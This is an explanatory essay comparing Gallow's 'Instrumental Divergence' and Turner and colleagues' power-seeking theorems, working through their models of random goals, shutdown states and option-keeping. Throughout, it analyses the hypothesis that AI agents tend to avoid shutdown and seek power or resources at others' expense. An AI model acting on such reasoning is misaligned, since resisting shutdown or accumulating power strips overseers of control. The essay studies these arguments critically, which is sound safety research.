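# Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" and Turner's power-seeking theorems compared

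## The two papers and the questions they ask

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals, which are things they want for their own sake, are likely to pursue the same means to those goals, such as survival, resources or power. The thesis plays a large part in arguments that advanced AI is dangerous because, if it is true, even a machine with a harmless goal might compete with people for resources and resist shutdown.

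Two formal papers study what an ideally rational agent would do if we knew nothing about its goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in many environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds three biases in the choices of an agent with random desires, but concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false. The papers define goals, choices and convergence differently, so these conclusions are not opposite answers to the same question.

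Alexander Turner was a graduate student at Oregon State University when he wrote the first paper with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and his adviser, Prasad Tadepalli. It appeared in the 2021 proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In earlier work, Turner had penalised agents for changing their ability to achieve randomly generated goals and found that they did less unwanted damage. He told the podcast AXRP that he had no formal explanation for this, and that he wrote the power-seeking paper to find out what in the structure of the world caused it.

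J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher then at the Australian Catholic University, worked on the thesis as a fellow of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on 14 June 2023, and the journal *Philosophical Studies* published the finished article online on 6 April 2024.

### Bostrom's thesis

Both papers start from the same statement by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defended two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have calculating digits of π as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis limits how much this variety matters. Bostrom argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely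 to pursue them.

He listed five such things: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. An agent that stays alive is more likely to get what it wants, whatever that is, and an agent whose desires change will stop working for what it wants now. Later writers, including Turner, added power to the list.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took the two theses to suggest that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligent machine. Even a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. Humans could be a threat and are certainly a physical resource. Gallow points out that Bostrom never states this argument carefully and hedges most of it, writing only that its outlines are beginning to show.

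### Worth having and worth pursuing

Bostrom's statement moves from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. Gallow splits this into two claims. The first is that power, technology, resources and so on would likely be valuable for a superintelligent agent to have. The second is that it will likely be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow uses the name "instrumental convergence thesis" only for the second.

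Gallow uses money as an example. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. Whether a means is worth pursuing depends on what the agent would have to give up for it, the odds of success, the consequences of failure and the alternatives. Talk of incentives tends to obscure this. "The agent will be incentivised to get resources" can mean that resources would be useful once the agent had them, or that pursuing them is its best option. Gallow complains that people establish the first and then assume the second.

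One could reply that the drawbacks of getting resources would be so minor for a superintelligence that the gap would close. This reply has some force, because a means that helps with the goal and has no drawbacks is worth taking. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be minor has already assumed something about the agent's desires. If we take the orthogonality thesis seriously, we aren't entitled to that assumption.

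Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, credits Gallow and draws the same distinction, and shows that several recent defenders of the thesis state only its first half. His example involves competing values instead of time and risk. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Both examples show that the claim about pursuit needs its own argument, though neither shows that superintelligent agents will leave resources alone.

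Gallow tests only the claim about pursuit. A prediction of catastrophe is a prediction about behaviour, and for that, Gallow argues, we need to know what the agent would rationally do. He finds parts of the claim about value plausible, and on some definitions it is trivially true. If "power" just means the ability to pursue your ends at no cost, then power is valuable in the same sense that cost-free birthday candles are. Whether the claim about pursuit follows from the claim about value makes no difference to his project.

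### Sia and expected utility

Gallow calls his agent Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He models her situation with the ordinary tools of decision theory. A world is one complete way things might turn out, for all Sia knows. Her goal is a desire function *D*, which gives each world *W* a number, higher the better that world satisfies her. For each act *A* open to her there is also a probability *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*), which is how likely *W* is on the supposition that she does *A*. The expected utility of the act is the average of her numbers, weighted by those probabilities:

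EU(*A*) = Σ *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) · *D*(*W*), summed over all worlds.

If Sia is rational, she picks the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose act *A* leads to world 1 or world 2 with equal probability, while act *B* leads to world 3 for certain. If Sia values the three worlds at 10, 0 and 4, then *A* is worth 5 and *B* is worth 4, so she does *A*. If the acts and their possible outcomes stay the same but she values world 1 at only 6, then *A* is worth 3 and she does *B*.

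Gallow does the reverse. He holds the decision fixed, treats Sia's desires as a random draw from all possible desire functions, and asks how likely each act is to be best. When a reader of the draft doubted that the models had much to do with reality, Gallow replied in the discussion under *Instrumental Convergence?* that his account of rationality was standard expected utility theory and that objections should focus on how he distributed probability over desires.

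Gallow does not also assign probabilities to the decisions Sia could face, because he knows of no natural way to do it. Some of his results hold for every decision she could face, but others hold only for decisions with a particular structure, and the model gives us no way to work out how common those decisions are.

### States, rewards and discounting

Turner's setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by collecting rewards. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and fixed probabilities of moving from state to state after each action. The agent's goal is a reward function, which gives a number to each state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and its counterpart in Gallow's paper is a contingency plan.

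Turner and colleagues compare plans by adding up the rewards each one collects, with a reward that arrives after *t* steps multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An agent with γ near 0 cares only about the next step or so, while one with γ near 1 looks far ahead. In the limit where γ equals 1, they use the average reward per step, so only the states where the agent ends up matter. An optimal plan has the highest total, and they use optimal plans to stand in for highly intelligent agents.

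A terminal state is one the agent can never leave, which makes it a natural model of shutdown or death. In the paper's running example, the agent starts at a fork where it can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or go straight to a terminal state. Each room has two states past its entrance. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either one, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one and can visit the other only by going back and forth.

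Thorstad gives rewards for this example that favour shutdown. The terminal state has a reward of 3, the two inner states on the left have 2 each, the two on the right have 1 each, and the fork and entrances have 0. With γ = ½, shutdown yields 3 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 3. Going left yields nothing at the entrance and 2 at every later step, for a total of 2 × (¼ + ⅛ + …) = 1. Going right yields ½, so the agent shuts itself down. If the 3 is swapped with one of the 1s on the right, shutdown yields 1, left still yields 1, and right yields 1½, so the agent goes right.

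Clearly no theorem could say that every reward function favours staying active. Turner and colleagues make a claim about most of them.

### Two tests for convergence

Gallow counts an act as convergent if Sia chooses it from a menu of *n* acts with probability above 1/*n*, the probability it would have if all the acts were equally likely. With ten acts on the menu, one that she picks 12 per cent of the time counts as convergent. Gallow acknowledges that this threshold is low. He remarks that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are not at all likely to say either. His wording is slightly inconsistent, since in places he writes of "better than even odds", which matches the 1/*n* threshold only when there are two acts.

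For Turner and colleagues, an action tends to be optimal if it is optimal for most reward functions. Their theorems compare two actions. "Most" means that, for any reward function, among all the ways of redistributing its rewards across the states, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second. This definition doesn't yield a probability or require assumptions about how likely any particular goal is.

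Gallow's test compares an act with the average for its menu, while a comparison of Turner's kind sets it against a single rival. The two can give different results even when both use the same goals. Suppose three acts are uniquely best for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of goals. The second act beats the third in a comparison of Turner's kind, but it fails Gallow's test because 30 per cent is less than a third. An act that passes Gallow's test, however, always beats at least one rival, because the shares add up to 100 per cent and so the acts on a menu of *n* can't all have more than 1/*n*.

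Neither test shows whether an agent is likely, all things considered, to take a given action. An action that tends to be optimal in Turner's sense may be only slightly more likely to be optimal than the alternative, or just as likely, and an action that is convergent in Gallow's sense may still be unlikely.

### What each paper concludes

Gallow finds that, even if Sia's desires are random, rationality biases her towards acts that leave less to chance, keeping her present desires, and choices that allow more choices later. Of these, only keeping her desires is on Bostrom's list. Gallow grants that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but judges it "mostly false", and holds that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's conclusion about catastrophe. He thinks we need empirical work on what desires, if any, such systems are likely to have in order to learn how dangerous they are.

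Gallow calls the thesis "mostly false" because, for most of the means on the list, there are decisions in which Sia is no more likely to pursue them than not. But Bostrom spoke of a wide range of situations, not all of them, so his thesis can be true despite many exceptions. Refuting it would require some idea of how often the exceptions arise, and Gallow reasonably declines to put probabilities on decisions. His results count more heavily against the view that the thesis follows from rationality alone.

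Turner and colleagues conclude that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal plans tend to seek power, by which they mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Many environments in which the agent can shut down or die have these symmetries. In those environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available, and agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

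They also caution that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". The theorems cover optimal plans in finite MDPs, but in many real tasks the agent sees only part of its situation, and the plans that machines learn are rarely optimal. Designers also usually try to specify a good reward function, so an arbitrary one may be a poor guide to what they build.

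### What Gallow says about Turner

Gallow wrote after Turner but hardly addresses Turner's theorems directly. The author's version of "Instrumental Divergence" mentions the earlier paper three times. In the main text, Gallow lists it among works that treat power as a convergent value. In one note, he cites it as defining "power" as having more available options. This is slightly inaccurate, because Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals and then prove that it tends to grow with options. In another note, he lists it among formal studies that assume "small-world" decisions, in which two different acts can lead to the same world, so the agent may be unable to care which act it took. Gallow thinks real agents do not face such decisions.

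The published article lists Turner's paper in its references, but its appendix, where Gallow proves his five propositions, does not discuss Turner's theorems. Readers who want a detailed comparison therefore have to reconstruct it from the mathematics of the two models and from later commentators. Thorstad discusses both papers. Readers also argued with Gallow in the comments on his draft, and one objected that he should have applied the 1/*n* test to an agent's first move, not to whole sequences of actions.

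## What the goals are about and how they are drawn at random

Both papers cover a range of goals rather than one particular goal, so their results depend on what a goal assigns numbers to (worlds for Gallow, states for Turner) and on how much weight each goal gets.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow assumes that there are finitely many worlds. He counts Sia's desires as "sampled randomly" if our probabilities for them meet four conditions:

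- Continuity: the number she gives to each world comes from a continuous distribution, so exact ties have probability zero.
- Equal means: we expect every world to satisfy her to the same degree, μ.
- Symmetry: for each world, a value some distance above μ is as likely as a value the same distance below it.
- Independence: learning how much she values some worlds tells us nothing about how much she values the others.

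These conditions are meant to avoid favouring some desires over others, since the orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to. They allow different worlds to have different distributions. For example, Sia's value for one world could be uniformly distributed between 4 and 6 and her value for another between 0 and 10, since both average 5. For some results Gallow makes a stronger assumption, which he calls normal sampling, that the values are independent draws from a single normal distribution.

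Gallow's conditions can be met even if desires are unbounded, because independent normal distributions meet them and cover every real number. One reader of Gallow's draft had doubted this. No distribution can give all real numbers equal weight, but Gallow doesn't need one that does.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

The amount of detail in a world also matters. Gallow contrasts small-world decisions, in which two acts can lead to the same world, with grand-world decisions, in which each world includes Sia's choice of act. In a grand-world decision, Sia can therefore care about the act itself.

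Gallow's example is a decision called Certain and Uncertain Acts. For every world, Sia has an act that is sure to bring it about. She also has an uncertain act that might bring about any of them. Suppose there are three worlds, which she values at 9, 4 and 2, and the uncertain act gives each a one-in-three chance. The uncertain act is worth the average, 5, while the best certain act is worth 9. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so whatever Sia desires, the uncertain act is never better than every certain one. It ties with the best certain act only when she values all the worlds equally.

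According to Gallow's Proposition 1, if two acts give different probabilities to the worlds, then infinitely many desires favour the first act and infinitely many favour the second. To prove this, he picks a set of worlds that act *A* makes more likely than act *B* does, and has Sia value the worlds in that set more than the rest. In the example, if she values worlds 2 and 3 at 1 and world 1 at 0, the uncertain act is worth ⅔, which is more than the act that guarantees world 1 but less than the acts that guarantee world 2 or world 3.

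Proposition 2 is stronger but holds only in grand-world decisions. For any act *A* in such a decision, infinitely many desires make *A* better than every alternative, because Sia can value every world in which she does *A* more than any world in which she doesn't. In a grand-world version of the example, she might prefer not to know what the future holds, and so take the uncertain act.

Neither proposition counts against the instrumental convergence thesis, because the thesis is about what agents are likely to do, not what some possible agent would do. But the choice between small and grand worlds affects the probabilities too. With three outcomes and randomly sampled desires, Sia takes the uncertain act with probability zero in the small-world version. In the grand-world version, with desires sampled from a normal distribution, she takes it about 19 per cent of the time and each certain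 act about 27 per cent.

Gallow thinks real agents face grand-world decisions because the real world leaves nothing out. Suppose Sia most wants to calculate digits of π and could take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms. When we estimate how likely she is to take that break, we should allow for the possibility that she would rather not interrupt her calculations.

This is a good reason to let Sia care about her acts, but independence is a much stronger assumption. It implies that her loving an outcome reached by one route is no evidence that she would like the same outcome reached by another. If she cared a great deal about outcomes and only slightly about routes, the uncertain act's 19 per cent would fall back towards zero.

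### Counting rearrangements

A reward function's orbit is the set of all functions produced by permuting its rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues use "for most" to refer to a count of the orbit's members, so they don't need to choose a distribution over goals.

Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen, in the hall or off. It starts in the kitchen, where it can stay, move to the hall or switch itself off for good. In the hall it can stay or go back. It maximises its average reward over the long run, so the best plan is to go to the state with the highest reward and remain there. If the rewards are 5, 2 and 0, the orbit has six members:

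| Kitchen | Hall | Off | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | Shut down |

Staying on is better in four of the orbit's six members and shutdown is better in two, and the same is true for any three different rewards. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the orbit has only three members. Staying on is strictly better in one of them and ties with shutdown in the other two. If all three rewards are equal, the orbit has one member, and the two options tie. "For most" requires only that staying on be strictly better in at least as many members as shutdown is, which is true in all these cases.

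The general proof swaps rewards instead of listing the members. Swapping the rewards of the off state and the kitchen turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. Two different functions never turn into the same one, so at least as many members favour staying on as favour shutdown. In larger environments, Turner and colleagues look for a swap with the same effect. One exists, roughly, when the options available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, with the states relabelled.

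Turner and colleagues apply the same procedure to beliefs about the reward function. Suppose the robot's designers are 90 per cent sure that only the off state carries a reward and 10 per cent sure that only the kitchen does. This belief also has six versions, and shutdown is probably optimal in only two of them. But the designers' actual belief is one of those two, so they should expect the robot to shut down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their count gives every member of the orbit equal weight, although people may in practice be more likely to specify some members than others.

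### Where the assumptions overlap

Turner and colleagues' Lemma B.3 connects the two approaches. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, swapping rewards between states, such as the kitchen and the hall, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. That joint distribution is the only member of its own orbit, so a count over the orbit has one entry and "for most" becomes an ordinary inequality: the favoured option is at least as likely to be optimal as its rival. If the robot's three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each state has a one-in-three chance of having the highest reward. Staying on is then optimal with probability ⅔ and shutdown with probability ⅓.

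Those uniform rewards also meet all of Gallow's conditions, if we let states play the part of worlds. They are continuous and independent, and each is symmetric about a mean of ½. Independent normal rewards would do as well, at least for the theorems about which actions are optimal. (The results about POWER, the paper's formal measure of power, need rewards with upper and lower limits.)

Each set of assumptions allows distributions that the other rules out. Gallow allows some worlds to have a wider spread of values than others, which would give an orbit with several members. Lemma B.3 allows lopsided distributions, such as one where most states are nearly worthless and a few are extremely valuable, but Gallow's symmetry condition rules these out. Where both sets of assumptions hold, any disagreement between the papers must come from something other than the shape of the distribution.

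### Rewards for states and values for histories

A bigger difference appears when the agent acts over time. A world in Gallow's sense includes the whole of history. Turner and colleagues instead calculate a history's value from the rewards of the states in it, so histories that share states get related values.

The robot has four plans: stay in the kitchen, move to the hall and stay there, go back and forth between the two, or shut down. Going back and forth earns an average reward halfway between the rewards of the two rooms, so it is never strictly the best plan. Turner and colleagues call such plans dominated and leave them out of their comparisons. Gallow treats the four resulting histories as separate worlds. If their values are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, going back and forth is best a quarter of the time.

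The gap grows with the length of the history. Suppose the robot stays on for ten steps and chooses one of two rooms at each. There are 1,024 histories, but under a reward function their values all depend on just two numbers, the rewards for the kitchen and the hall. If those rewards are independent with equal variance, the total for ten steps in the kitchen has a correlation of 0.99 with the total for nine steps in the kitchen and one in the hall. Under Gallow's independence condition, the correlation is zero.

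Turner discussed this difference with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a running thread on the Alignment Forum. Ngo began by questioning the claim that "most" utility functions lead to convergent behaviour, because it depends so heavily on how one counts them. He imagined a simple agent that takes some of its actions at random. Any simple utility function would eventually fail to fit the agent's actions, so the agent could only be described as maximising an extremely complex one. There are a great many such functions, and the behaviour they describe need not converge.

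Turner replied that most reward functions lead to convergent behaviour, but he shared Ngo's intuition that utility functions drawn uniformly over "universe-histories" might not. He thought reward functions have a structure that encourages power-seeking. Rewards usually add up over time, so an agent that has found a way to earn reward can often use it again, which gives it a reason to stay safe. Rewards also depend on what the agent observes, which ties its goal to its own continued experience. Turner added that if simpler utility functions over histories get more weight, the power-seeking ones might still be in the majority.

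So Turner did not expect his results to carry over automatically to the kind of goals that Gallow studies. Random goals over histories can still make shutdown less attractive, as they do in the robot's case. Shutdown is best for a quarter of these goals, compared with a third of random reward functions, because a goal over histories can also favour going back and forth.

### Similar things and similar values

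One reader of Gallow's draft objected that the independence assumption is badly wrong in practice, because we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Another suggested replacing it with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at nearby points can be positively correlated.

This objection weakens some of Gallow's results more than others. If Sia's values for the worlds are jointly normal with equal means, she is still equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences, however strongly the values are correlated. But correlation does affect how often each act is best out of three or more. Suppose three acts lead to three different worlds, two of which are almost identical. Sia will value those two almost equally, so the third world is best about half the time instead of a third of the time.

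Gallow's response to a different critic also applies here. He said he had picked the most natural distribution he could think of, trying to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis, and asked what the right one would be. This is a fair question for someone who defends the thesis, but it is less effective against a critic who thinks no distribution chosen without empirical evidence would tell us much.

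The same objection could undermine Turner's counts. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of all the options the agent would have elsewhere, so for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as good as going anywhere else. In the robot's case, replacing the off state with ten such states would raise the chance that the robot should leave the house for good from ⅓ to ⅚.

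Thorstad takes this to be a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, we have an easy way to make them safe. If they would recognize that its states are much the same and value them similarly, we can't infer much from the number of states on either side. The second option seems clearly more plausible. The number of states in an environment depends partly on how finely someone chose to describe it, and a sophisticated agent's preferences shouldn't change with the description.

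### Goals that come from training

The reader who objected to independence thought the idea of a randomly selected goal was "highly arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst". On this view, the only distribution worth considering is the one that actual training procedures produce, and that distribution is far from obviously dangerous.

Neither paper models training. Gallow notes that if we train Sia for a task, she may be more likely to want to do that task than anything else. He calls this a fair concern but sets it aside to see what follows if we grant that her desires are random. Turner and colleagues say that even well-meaning designers may find it hard to pick an orbit member that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

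Thorstad makes this point against Turner. In his example from the first section, the agent shuts itself down, but one rearrangement of its rewards would make it go right instead. Another, swapping the shutdown state's 3 with one of the 2s on the left, would make it go left, provided it is far-sighted (with γ = ½ it would still shut down). But the agent maximises the values it has, and Thorstad calls what it would do with rearranged values "motivationally inert".

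Gallow considers the reply that the agent is lucky to have values that favour shutdown and could easily have ended up with a rearrangement of them. He answers with an analogy. When an old lady needs to cross the street, he values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four acts, 18 give a crime the highest value. It doesn't follow that he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would hardly raise the chance that he commits one. He thinks a superintelligent agent with a decent capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data would be in a similar position.

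The argument succeeds against anyone who reads the share of an orbit as a probability, a reading that Turner and colleagues warn against in their footnote. Thorstad's optimism about what training would produce is a separate, empirical claim that the analogy can't establish. We know from experience that people who grow up in ordinary circumstances mostly don't rob old ladies, but we don't yet have comparable experience with superintelligent agents. If random goals are a poor guide to trained agents, then Gallow's results give us no more reason to be reassured about those agents than Turner's give us to be alarmed.

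### Agents that are not optimal

The 2021 theorems cover only optimal plans. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed this restriction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any procedure whose choices depend on a parameter, such as a reward function. Roughly, the procedure is retargetable from option *A* to option *B* if there is a permutation that turns every parameter for which it favours *A* into one for which it favours *B*. Such a procedure favours *B* for most parameters, in the orbit sense.

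This doesn't require the agent to be any good at getting reward. Suppose the robot ends up in its best state only 60 per cent of the time and in each of the other two 20 per cent of the time. It is still more likely to stay on than to shut down in four of the six cases in the table. The same is true of a robot that always goes to its worst state. The extension therefore answers the complaint that real agents are not optimal, but not Thorstad's objection, because it still counts permutations regardless of which ones training is likely to produce.

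Turner has since come to doubt how the 2021 paper uses reward. In an exchange with Turner, Ngo argued that the goals an agent might learn are very different from the reward functions it might be trained on. Whatever the reward, training might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing agents that plan towards outcomes. Ngo also thought it misguided to study optimal policies, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Turner defended optimal agents as a simplified first step. He later added that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring the point had been a serious error that made his own work much less impactful.

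On this later view, reward is a signal that shapes an agent during training, and the agent need not end up wanting it. Turner cites humans as evidence, since reinforcement learning plays a large part in how we learn, yet we care about many things besides reward. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the same thread that this is very weak evidence, because evolution selected us to care about the outside world and could have produced that concern by other means. If there was an 80 per cent chance that humans would care about things besides reward even if reinforcement learning usually produced reward-seekers, the human case could raise the odds that it usually doesn't by a factor of at most 1.25.

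Turner still thinks the theorems are informative, but about the utility functions an agent uses internally to plan rather than about optimal policies for a reward function. Read that way, his reward functions play the same role as Sia's desires, although they still assign value to states in the agent's model of the world rather than to whole histories.

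## Comparing whole plans and comparing first moves

Gallow's Proposition 3 states that if Sia's desires are a random draw, they are just as likely to make act *A* better than act *B* as to make *B* better than *A*. This holds for any two acts in any decision, in small worlds and grand worlds alike. Turner and colleagues prove that some actions are optimal for more goals than others. Both results are correct, and they are compatible because Proposition 3 compares two single options, while Turner's theorems compare first moves, which can leave many options open.

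### Why any two acts are even

The proof looks at the difference between the expected utilities of the two acts:

*Z* = Σ [*P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) − *P*<sub>B</sub>(*W*)] · *D*(*W*), summed over all worlds.

Sia prefers *A* if *Z* is positive and *B* if it is negative. The weights in square brackets sum to zero because each act's probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every world's value therefore leaves *Z* unchanged, so we can measure each value by its difference from the common mean, μ. If we reflect every value about μ, *Z* changes sign but keeps its size. Since the values are independent and symmetric about μ, the reflected desires are as likely as the original ones. So for every desire function that favours *A*, an equally likely one favours *B* by the same margin.

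In the earlier example, Sia values three worlds at 9, 4 and 2. If μ is 5, flipping these values around μ gives 1, 6 and 8. The flip lowers the value of the act that guarantees world 1 from 9 to 1. The uncertain act, which gives each world a one-in-three chance, is worth 5 either way.

Gallow points out that Proposition 3 does not imply that all the acts on a menu are equally likely to be best. For example, in the small-world version, the uncertain act beats each of the three certain acts half the time but never beats all three at once.

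### Two plans in a Markov decision process

The same proof works in Turner's setting. A plan's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where each state's weight is the discounted number of times the agent visits it. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every plan, so when we subtract one plan's value from another's, the weights again sum to zero. If the rewards are independent draws from a single continuous, symmetric distribution, then for any two plans with different weights, each is better than the other with probability 1/2.

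The paper's running example includes a plan to shut down and a plan to go right and stay in one particular inner state. With γ = ½, and leaving out the fork's own reward, the first plan is worth the terminal state's reward, and the second is worth the average of the entrance's reward and the inner state's. The two plans are still even, although the first depends on one reward and the second on two.

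Proposition 3 requires rewards to be distributed symmetrically. Suppose instead that each state has a one-in-ten chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise a reward of 0. The plan that averages two rewards is then better than shutdown 17 per cent of the time and worse 10 per cent of the time, and the rest are ties. Turner's theorems don't require symmetry. But when rewards are symmetric, Proposition 3 holds in the same environments where Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour staying active, so it can't be evidence against their theorems.

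### Why going right beats going left

An agent choosing a first move can group its plans by the move they begin with and ask which move leads to the best plan, instead of comparing single plans. In Proposition 6.9, Turner and colleagues prove that a move that keeps more options open tends to be the one that leads to the best plan.

After entering the left-hand room, the agent has four possible futures. It can go to either of the two inner states first, then settle in the lower one or keep moving between the two. The right-hand room has a copy of each of these futures, plus two more in which the agent settles in the upper state.

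Each state on the left has a counterpart on the right, and we can swap the rewards of each pair. Suppose the best future on the left was worth *L* before the swap and the best on the right was worth *R*, with *L* greater than *R*. After the swap, the right side includes a copy of the left's original best future, so it is worth at least *L*. Every future on the left is now worth what its counterpart on the right was worth before, so the left side is worth at most *R*. The swap has therefore turned a reward function that favours left into one that favours right.

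With Thorstad's rewards and γ = ½, for example, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth ½. The swap exchanges these two values.

Some reward functions favour right both before and after the swap. Suppose that only the upper states carry rewards, 6 on the left and 5 on the right. The agent can visit the upper left state only every other step, so going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 2½. After the swap, left is worth 1⅔ and right is worth 3. Because of cases like this, right can be favoured more often than left, rather than equally often.

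For its claim about which move is optimal, the proposition requires not only a copy but also that the agent can reach the states in either room only by choosing left or right at the fork. Otherwise the swap could also raise the value of some third move, which might then be better than both. Turner and colleagues also claim that going right tends to lead to states with more POWER, their measure of the ability to achieve goals. For this claim, the agent must be unable to return to the fork after going left. The running example meets both conditions, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry conditions of this kind are hard to satisfy.

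The result covers every discount rate from 0 to 1. At γ = 0, however, the agent considers only the next state, so with independent, identically distributed rewards it is as likely to prefer the left entrance as the right one. The extra futures on the right affect its choice only when γ is above 0.

Proposition 6.9 doesn't give the size of the advantage, but we can work it out for a particular distribution. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises its average reward, then going right is best about 47 per cent of the time, going left 29 per cent and shutting down 24 per cent. Compared only with shutting down, going left is better 58 per cent of the time, but it still fails Gallow's 1/*n* test because 29 per cent is less than a third.

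### Take or Wait

Gallow gives his own example of a first move that leaves many plans open. In Take or Wait, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends once she takes a prize. Gallow stipulates that a world includes only her choices and the prize she gets.

Suppose there are five prizes, *a* to *e*, and she has to take the fifth if she turns down the first four. She has five plans, one for each prize. If her values for the prizes are independent and identically distributed, each prize is her favourite with probability 1/5. So she takes *a* on the first day with probability 1/5 and waits with probability 4/5, even though, for any two prizes, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

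Whether this counts as convergence depends on whether we compare whole plans or first moves. Each of the five plans has a probability of exactly 1/5, so none passes Gallow's test. Of the two first moves, waiting has a probability of 4/5, well above the threshold of ½. Gallow compares first moves here and concludes that Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Thorstad notes that this resembles Turner and colleagues' finding about keeping options open.

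The exact figure depends on the prizes having identical distributions. Gallow's weaker conditions for random sampling allow the agent's value for *a* to vary far more than her values for the others. *a* might then be either her favourite or her least favourite nearly every time, and she would take it on the first day almost half the time. She can't take it more than half the time, because for *a* to be her favourite she has to prefer it to *b*, which she does only half the time.

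Turner's result applies to the same tree if each prize is a terminal state and each day is a state the agent passes through. For an agent that maximises average reward, only the final prize then matters. Theorem 6.13 in Turner's paper compares sets of these long-run outcomes. Swapping *a* with *b* turns the set containing only *a* into a subset of the set containing *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, so for most reward functions, ending up with one of the later prizes is at least as good as ending up with *a*.

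The theorem concerns where agents end up and, in general, doesn't determine how they get there. But in this tree the agent can get *a* only by taking it on the first day and the other prizes only by waiting, so the theorem also determines the first move. If all the rewards differ, *a* has the highest reward of the five prizes in exactly a fifth of the orbit. Gallow and Turner therefore agree that waiting is favoured and by how much. Their different kinds of goals don't matter here, because each prize corresponds to one history and one terminal state.

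If γ is less than 1, Proposition 6.9 no longer covers the tree. An agent that takes *a* stays in one state from the first step onwards, and no plan that begins with waiting does this, so the waiting plans don't include a copy of taking *a*. Proposition 3 still gives a partial result if rewards are independent, identically distributed and symmetric. Taking *a* is then as likely to do better than waiting one day and taking *b* as it is to do worse, so taking *a* can't be best more than half the time, at any discount rate.

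### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make a series of choices. On the resolute view, Sia picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it later stops being the best thing to do. On the more orthodox sophisticated view, she works backwards from the last stage to the present, and at each stage she takes her predicted later choices as given.

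Gallow uses a decision called Pay for Ignorance to show that comparing whole plans and comparing first moves can give different results. Sia wants only paperclips. She can pay 90 of them now, and later she can pay 1 more. A perfect predictor has already given her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would make the later payment. If she doesn't pay the 90, she learns the prediction before making her second choice.

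Gallow supposes that Sia does whatever she would be most glad to learn she had done. Before she knows the prediction, she would be glad to learn that she pays the 1 paperclip, since that would mean she gets the 100. Once she knows it, paying would only lose her a paperclip. A sophisticated Sia foresees this and pays 90 to avoid learning the prediction, which leaves her with 9. A resolute Sia keeps the 90, pays the 1 as planned and ends up with 99.

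Gallow says that resolute and sophisticated agents both favour choices that lead to more choices, but for different reasons, and that we have no reason to expect the bias to be the same size in both. In Take or Wait, a resolute Sia waits because most plans involve waiting, while a sophisticated Sia waits because she compares *a* with the best of all the later prizes.

In Take or Wait, these two explanations describe the same calculation. On day four, a sophisticated Sia would take whichever of *d* and *e* she prefers. On day three, she would compare *c* with that prize, and so on back to the first day, when she compares *a* with the best of the rest. She ends up with her favourite of the five prizes, as does a resolute Sia, so both wait with probability 4/5.

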